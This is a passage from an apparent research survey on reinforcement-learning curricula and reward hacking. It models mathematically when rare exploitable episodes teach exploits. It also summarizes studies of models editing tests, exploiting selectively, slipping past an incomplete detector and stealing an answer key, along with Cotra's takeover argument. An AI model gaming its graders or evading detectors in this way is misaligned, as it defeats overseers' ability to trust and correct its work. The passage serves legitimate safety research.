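A bin whose running average is higher by 1 therefore gets about 1.9 times the weight. Panaganti and colleagues trained three sizes of the Qwen3 model on about 14,100 problems and reported the best checkpoint of each run:

| Parameters | Pass@8, GRPO | Pass@8, Prompt-GDRO | Gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
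| 1.7 billion | 50.7% | 55.7% | 4.9 points | 9.7% |
| 4 billion | 56.3% | 63.7% | 7.4 points | 13.1% |
| 8 billion | 62.0% | 67.6% | 5.6 points | 9.0% |

In a smaller test on the MATH benchmark, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 33.9 to 39.6 percent, with one attempt per problem.

These gains show that difficulty helps identify where a model can still improve, but difficulty alone doesn't identify the prompts where a spurious cue fails. Suppose 10 percent of prompts involve hard mathematics, and a cue misleads the model in another 1 percent. If the model's success rates on the two kinds are similar, both fall in the same bin, where the hard prompts outnumber the misleading ones ten to one. Giving the bin more weight doesn't change that ratio, so if the cue is right in all the hard prompts, it is still right in 91 percent of the bin. Group DRO had the same problem with the mismatched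 groups of Zhou and colleagues.

Pass@8 can also hide a cue's effect. If the cue leads the model to a wrong answer in 70 percent of attempts, the chance that at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds is still 1 − 0.7<sup>8</sup>, or 94 percent. The prompt then falls in the top bin, alongside problems the model always solves.

At the opposite extreme, a cue misleads the model almost every time. If all four answers to a prompt are wrong, they get the same reward and every advantage is zero, so multiplying by 15 changes nothing. A model that answers correctly once in 100 attempts will get all four wrong 96 percent of the time. As with max-latest regret, the model has to succeed by chance before it can learn from its failures.

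Panaganti and colleagues say they have not systematically tested the method under distribution shift and that its curricula might overfit to peculiarities of the dataset. They leave adversaries that target brittle shortcuts to future work.

### Newer curricula and the goals that agents learn

Recent tests of adaptive curricula mostly measure skill. *DeliveryGym* (2026) trains agents to plan deliveries in a simulated city and targets practice at three known weaknesses: traffic violations, failure to reroute around obstacles, and poor coordination of competing orders. After 100 updates, the agents' income was 18 percent higher than with uniform sampling and 14 percent higher than when the same amount of targeted practice went to randomly chosen weaknesses. Targeting helped, but the researchers had to identify the weaknesses first, and we can't tell from higher income which goal an agent would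 pursue if earning income and achieving the intended goal required different actions.

The order of training in a curriculum may also affect an agent's goals. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) points out that adaptive methods keep changing the mixture of levels, so the future reward that the agent is trying to estimate keeps changing too. In Brown and Young's experiments, agents kept valuing features of their first goal after a second stage of training. Their method, latent policy gradients, can partly predict such effects by representing an agent's preferences with a few variables and simulating how training would change them. It predicted choices well even for kinds of training sequence not used to fit it. But their stages were fixed in advance, so the experiments don't show whether a curriculum that finds the corrective levels late can still undo an established proxy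 goal.

Curricula that rely on learned rewards need a further safeguard, because the reward can rise without the work improving. *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents on design tasks, partly with rewards from an AI judge. If the judge's reward rises in one environment while the score from an expert or a separate judge stays flat, its curriculum removes that environment until a person has reviewed it.

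## What if the reward itself is wrong in the rare episodes?

In the maze experiments, the reward was correct in the rare levels, so training on more of them corrected the agent. In other settings, the rare episodes are the ones where the reward is wrong. For example, a programming agent might earn full reward for passing a set of tests, and a few tasks might let it edit those tests. Editing the tests to make them pass would be reward hacking, which means obtaining high measured reward in ways the designer did not intend.

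Let *h* be the share of episodes that contain such an opening. Intended behavior earns the highest possible reward in all the others, but in these an exploit earns *D* more. The average measured reward of an agent that always acts as intended then falls short of the maximum by

$$hD.$$

With *h* = 0.01 and *D* = 0.5, the shortfall is 0.005, so training that ends within 0.01 of the maximum may leave this agent unchanged. The arithmetic is the same as in Theorem 1, but here the intended behavior takes the place of the cue that usually works, and weak selection helps to preserve it.

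| | Reward correct in the rare episodes | Reward wrong in the rare episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior that earns almost full reward | Pursuing the proxy goal | Acting as intended |
| Average reward it gives up | α*d* | *hD* |
| Expected effect of more weight on the rare episodes | The agent learns the intended goal | The agent learns the exploit |

The last entry on the right is an inference from the theory, not an experimental result. An adversary that maximizes regret under the measured reward would choose the episodes with an opening, because the well-behaved agent's regret is *D* there and zero elsewhere. Training only on those episodes would raise the agent's shortfall from 0.005 to 0.5, so a tolerance of 0.01 would no longer protect the intended behavior.

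Impossible tasks, which a regret-based curriculum normally skips, make this worse. If an agent can overwrite the tests, the best measured return on such a task rises from 0 to 1. An agent that leaves the tests alone then has a regret of 1, so the curriculum keeps repeating the task.

### A policy that exploits selectively

An agent need not choose between always acting as intended and always trying the exploit. It could exploit only where it sees an opening. Suppose that *h* is 1 percent, *D* is 0.5, and trying the exploit in an ordinary episode earns nothing:

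| Policy | Ordinary episodes | Episodes with an opening | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always acts as intended | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.995 |
| Always tries the exploit | 0 | 1.0 | 0.010 |
| Exploits only where it sees an opening | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.000 |

The selective policy earns the most, but only if it recognizes openings accurately. Each false alarm loses a full point, so if the policy mistook more than about 0.5 percent of ordinary episodes for openings, it would earn less than a policy that always acts as intended. A model may learn to recognize openings before it makes much use of them. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) describes a precursor to visible reward hacking, in which a model learns to judge whether an answer is correct and to predict whether the proxy reward will accept it.

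Training reward doesn't show why a model exploits selectively. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that always marks difficult tests as "skip". This can be a narrow habit, without any reasoning about rewards. Another model might skip the same tests because it has worked out what the grader rewards. Both earn the same reward in training, but in a task without tests the habit has no effect, while the second model may look for another way to satisfy the grader. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* lists other motives that could produce the same hacking, such as a desire to appear successful.

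Good behavior is ambiguous too. A model that never exploits may have learned the intended goal, or it may never have noticed an opening.

### Do rare exploits favor reward-directed policies?

Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, argues that even rare mistakes in the reward favor policies directed at reward. Cotra imagines a company that trains a highly capable model on many tasks, largely with human feedback. The evaluators sometimes reward a false answer that they believe, or overlook harm. If the model could get more reward by deceiving them in even a few training situations, the best overall strategy is to pursue reward and watch for such chances. Better evaluators and targeted tests change which behavior gets the most reward, but they don't remove this incentive unless they eliminate every such situation.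 Even then, honesty would get only as much reward as pursuing reward does. Cotra considers it unclear which strategy training would then favor, but thinks the reward-directed one is more likely.

This argument is right about which policy earns the most reward, but training may not find that policy, because its advantage in reward may be only *hD*. Cotra anticipates this objection and calls it "dangerous and brittle" to rely on training that is powerful enough to produce a transformative model but too weak to find a strategy that predictably earns more.

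*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) disputes the inference that an agent that gets high reward must want reward. It calls an agent a reward optimizer only if the agent reliably chooses reward when it must choose between getting the reward and completing the task. Policy-gradient training, including GRPO, strengthens whatever computations led to rewarded actions. Those computations need not represent reward, and an agent that has never tried an exploit has received no reinforcement for it.

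Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, take a position between these two. If the reward is flawed, the intended motives earn less than the maximum reward, which makes them less likely but doesn't rule them out. A reward-directed motive could earn the maximum, but so could a collection of narrower motives, each active in its own context. Mallen and Shlegeris expect such a collection to do worse in unfamiliar environments, where the model has no suitable habit yet but may know what would earn reward. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward function, one narrow motive for each may be enough.

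*Physics of RL* turns part of this debate into a simple model. Let *p* be the probability that the model reasons about how to obtain reward in an episode. Its average reward is *S* when it does and *L* when it doesn't, so the expected reward is

$$R=pS+(1-p)L.$$

Raising *p* increases reward only if *S* exceeds *L*. If reasoning about the grader helps only through exploits, the difference is at most *hD*. But such reasoning might also help with ordinary tasks, for instance by clarifying a vague instruction, so its advantage isn't necessarily small when exploits are rare.

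In the simulations, reward-seeking took over once training included enough different environments. The rarer it was at the start, the more environments this took. The simulations assume that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers between environments at least as well as task-specific skills do. The post proposes experiments to test the model's assumptions, but they have not yet been run.

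Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can make language models more sensitive to what a grader wants. Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a model on documents implying that graders reward one coding style while another authority, such as the user, prefers the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed, then measured how far the two copies' styles differed in the direction of the grader's preference.

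They repeated this at several stages of a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training. The shift toward the grader's preference tended to grow during the run, while comparisons between other authorities stayed near zero. In a separate example, a model from late in a capabilities-focused run had to generate a random odd number. Stray text in the prompt indicated that the grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

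The clearest case of a reward-directed model comes from training where exploits were common. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on 80 environments they knew to be hackable. In simulated security tests, the trained model attacked outside computers to steal an answer key, which the starting model never did. The trained model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader and no opportunity to earn high reward through misconduct. The study doesn't show how rare reward hacking can be in training and still produce such a model.

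### An exploit has to occur before training can reinforce it

Supervised learning presents the rare examples with their labels on every pass through the data, but in reinforcement learning a model learns only from what it does. If it tries the exploit in a share *p* of the episodes that offer an opening, exploits make up only *hp* of its attempts.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) usually sampled 256 answers per training step, 16 for each of 16 problems. If *p* were 0.1 percent and every problem had an opening, an exploit would appear about once every four steps. If only 1 percent of the problems had an opening, an exploit would appear about once every 390 steps. Their average run lasted 232 steps, so many runs would end before the model received any reinforcement for the exploit.

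Once an exploit does appear, GRPO can reinforce it strongly. Suppose a model gives eight answers to a problem, and only the one that cheats earns a reward of 1. The mean reward is 1/8, so the cheating answer's standardized advantage is

$$\frac{1-\frac18}{\sqrt{\frac18\cdot\frac78}}=\sqrt7\approx2.65.$$

Each of the seven failures gets −0.38. Implementations that use the sample standard deviation give the cheating answer 2.47 instead. More generally, if *k* of eight answers succeed and the rest fail, each success has an advantage of √((8 − *k*)/*k*):

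| Successful answers | Advantage of each | Combined advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| 2 of 8 | 1.73 | 3.46 |
| 4 of 8 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.38 | 2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

Standardization also removes the effect of *D*'s size. If seven honest answers each receive a reward of 0.9 and one exploit receives 1.0, the exploit's advantage is still 2.65. The average shortfall *hD* can therefore understate how strongly GRPO reinforces a small gain once the model has found it. If honest answers already receive full reward, the exploit has no advantage over them, so an exploit gains most on problems where the model rarely succeeds honestly.

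### Experiments with small shares

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tested how the starting frequency *p* affects reward hacking. The company's researchers asked a language model with one billion parameters to write about an ancient forest. In each run they secretly rewarded one particular word, and counted the training steps until it appeared in half the responses:

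| Rewarded word | Share of responses before training | Steps to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7 percent when the run ended at step 100. Prime Intellect concludes that no starting frequency above zero is low enough to be safe. The table shows this only for starting frequencies down to 0.16 percent, and for a model that could earn the hidden reward in every response. If the reward had applied to only a few prompts, the model would have needed more time to discover it.

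The hidden word also spread more slowly when the model could gradually improve at the intended task. In other runs, the hidden word was "silver" and the model also had to meet visible requirements, such as writing exactly five sentences. When it earned credit only for meeting every requirement, which it almost never did, "silver" reached half the responses after 38 steps. When it earned partial credit on seven requirements, this took 77 steps. These results fit the GRPO calculation, because improving at the visible task gives honest responses an advantage of their own.

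Deng and colleagues studied a more realistic exploit in 325 training runs of Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Most runs used 992 programming problems whose prompts mentioned a test function without showing it. The model could earn full reward by writing its own version of the function and passing that version. Deng and colleagues defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half the answers used this exploit.

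A higher initial hacking rate did not always lead to an earlier onset. This doesn't contradict Prime Intellect's results, which come from one model and one writing task, whereas Deng and colleagues also varied the model and the training procedure. Sampling more answers per problem could bring the onset forward, as one would expect if the model first has to find the exploit by chance. Training on easy problems first could also bring it forward. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because the hard problems then come late in training, when few correct answers compete with the exploit.

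They also built a simulator, SimHack, that predicts the onset from a few smaller runs. Its median prediction was off by 11.3 percent on average, compared with 23.5 percent for an estimate from five real runs of the same training procedure. Four problem orders chosen using SimHack delayed the onset by an average of 96.6 percent relative to four baseline orders. These orders also raised accuracy without hacking by 4.7 percent in relative terms. Changing the order delays widespread hacking but does not remove the loophole.

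### Hacking examples in the fine-tuning data

Small shares of hacking can also enter before reinforcement learning, through fine-tuning examples. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this with an arithmetic game in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file with the problem and the file with the test. The measured reward checks only whether the test passes, while a separate true reward, used only for evaluation, checks the arithmetic.

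They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer. They kept the 15,599 that passed the test, of which about 1.2 percent were hacks. They fine-tuned models on these solutions and then trained the models with GRPO on 4,000 new problems, all of them exploitable.

Without this fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to hack during reinforcement learning. With it, several of the others did too. Qwen2.5-7B, which had not hacked before, hacked in 96 percent of its answers in the final evaluation, while Llama 3.1-8B stayed near zero. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the roughly 190 hacking examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, its hacking rate stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning.

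They then fine-tuned three smaller models on 2,000 examples each, with hacks making up 5, 10 or 20 percent:

| Approximate hacking rate after reinforcement learning | 5% hacks in fine-tuning data | 10% or 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |

Larger shares generally led to earlier hacking. Khalifa and colleagues attribute the effect to the share, since the dataset size was constant. But the number of hacking examples also rose, from 100 to 400, so either could explain the effect. Another of their results suggests that the share matters. Llama 3.2-3B hacked in less than 20 percent of answers after fine-tuning on the full dataset, which had more hacks (about 190) but a much lower share. But the full dataset also contained far more honest solutions, which may have made the model better at the game.

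Reinforcement learning spread the behavior to other tasks. Before any of this training, 4 percent of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, exploited those tests. Afterwards, 41 percent did. A model that learns to hack in a small share *h* of episodes might therefore also hack on other tasks, although in this experiment every training problem could be hacked.

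The 1.2 percent figure describes fine-tuning data and Prime Intellect's 0.16 percent describes the model's initial behavior, so neither is the share of exploitable episodes in reinforcement learning. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) included settings where only half the prompts allowed hacking, but did not test shares as low as a few percent. So none of these experiments can show the value of *h* at which the intended behavior stops surviving.

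### Repairing, removing or containing faulty episodes

Fixing the reward is the most direct remedy. If an attempt to overwrite the tests earns less reward than an honest solution, the episode discourages the hack instead of reinforcing it. Khalifa and colleagues approximated this by subtracting a penalty of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward for a hack. All three penalties brought the hacking rate of Qwen2.5-7B below 20 percent while its true reward continued to improve, and larger penalties worked better.

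However, a partial penalty discourages a hack only if enough of the other answers succeed honestly. With a penalty of 0.75, a hack still earns 0.25 while a failure earns zero. If the other seven answers fail, standardization gives the hack the same advantage as before, 2.65. If four of the others succeed honestly and three fail, the hack's advantage is −0.59, so training discourages it. On problems that the model can't solve, only a penalty that removes the whole reward takes away the hack's advantage.

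The penalty also has to cover every exploit. Using Qwen3-8B on the same arithmetic game, Ward and colleagues tested a detector that caught every answer replacing the test with one that always passes, but no other hacks. Training with a penalty eliminated the detected hack, but the model learned to delete the check on how often it used each number in about 26 percent of answers. Someone relying on the detector could have concluded that the hacking had stopped.

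Removing the faulty episodes eliminates the incentive to hack them without requiring a correct reward for them. If developers can identify these episodes and *h* is 1 percent, they lose only 1 percent of the training tasks. But removal doesn't discourage a hack that the model has already learned, because the model may have no chance to try it in the remaining episodes. Fine-tuning data are easier to clean because the dataset is fixed and developers only need to check it once. In the experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, removing the hacks before fine-tuning gave a true reward of about 0.78, the highest of the remedies they tried.

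Developers may not find every loophole. Deng and colleagues cite reports that new hacks and loopholes have begun to appear faster than developers can filter or fix them. Partial repair or removal still lowers *hD* in proportion to the share of episodes it covers. But by Cotra's argument, a capable model would have a reason to look for the remaining loopholes.

A third approach leaves the reward unchanged and limits what the model learns from faulty episodes. Ward and colleagues propose GRAFT, which adds two sets of new parameters to a model. When a detector flags an answer as a hack, training updates only one set, which the researchers remove after training. Unflagged answers update both. The detector doesn't affect the reward, so the model has no incentive to switch to hacks that the detector misses.

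With the same incomplete detector, GRAFT reduced hacking of all types to nearly zero after the removal. In a test version that did not allow hacking, the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. Separate training on programming problems without loopholes contributed to this gain. GRAFT also worked when only half the prompts allowed hacking, matching inoculation prompting and beating the other methods.

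In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that the exploit is acceptable, then remove that instruction when people use the model. The model is meant to associate the exploit with the instruction instead of learning to cheat in general. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, this nearly eliminated hacking once they removed the instruction, but it lowered the true reward early in training, which only partly recovered.

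*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether inoculation also limits broader harm. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and hints about how to cheat. Models that learned to hack did so in nearly every answer and became more willing to act harmfully in unrelated scenarios, such as framing a colleague for misconduct. Models trained with an inoculation prompt still hacked, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to hack. Models trained in a version with all the loopholes repaired also had low scores.

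Jose and Stastny tried to achieve the same result in advance by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. The model then described hacking more favorably, but its misalignment scores after reinforcement learning were higher, at 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to hack without the documents or an inoculation prompt.
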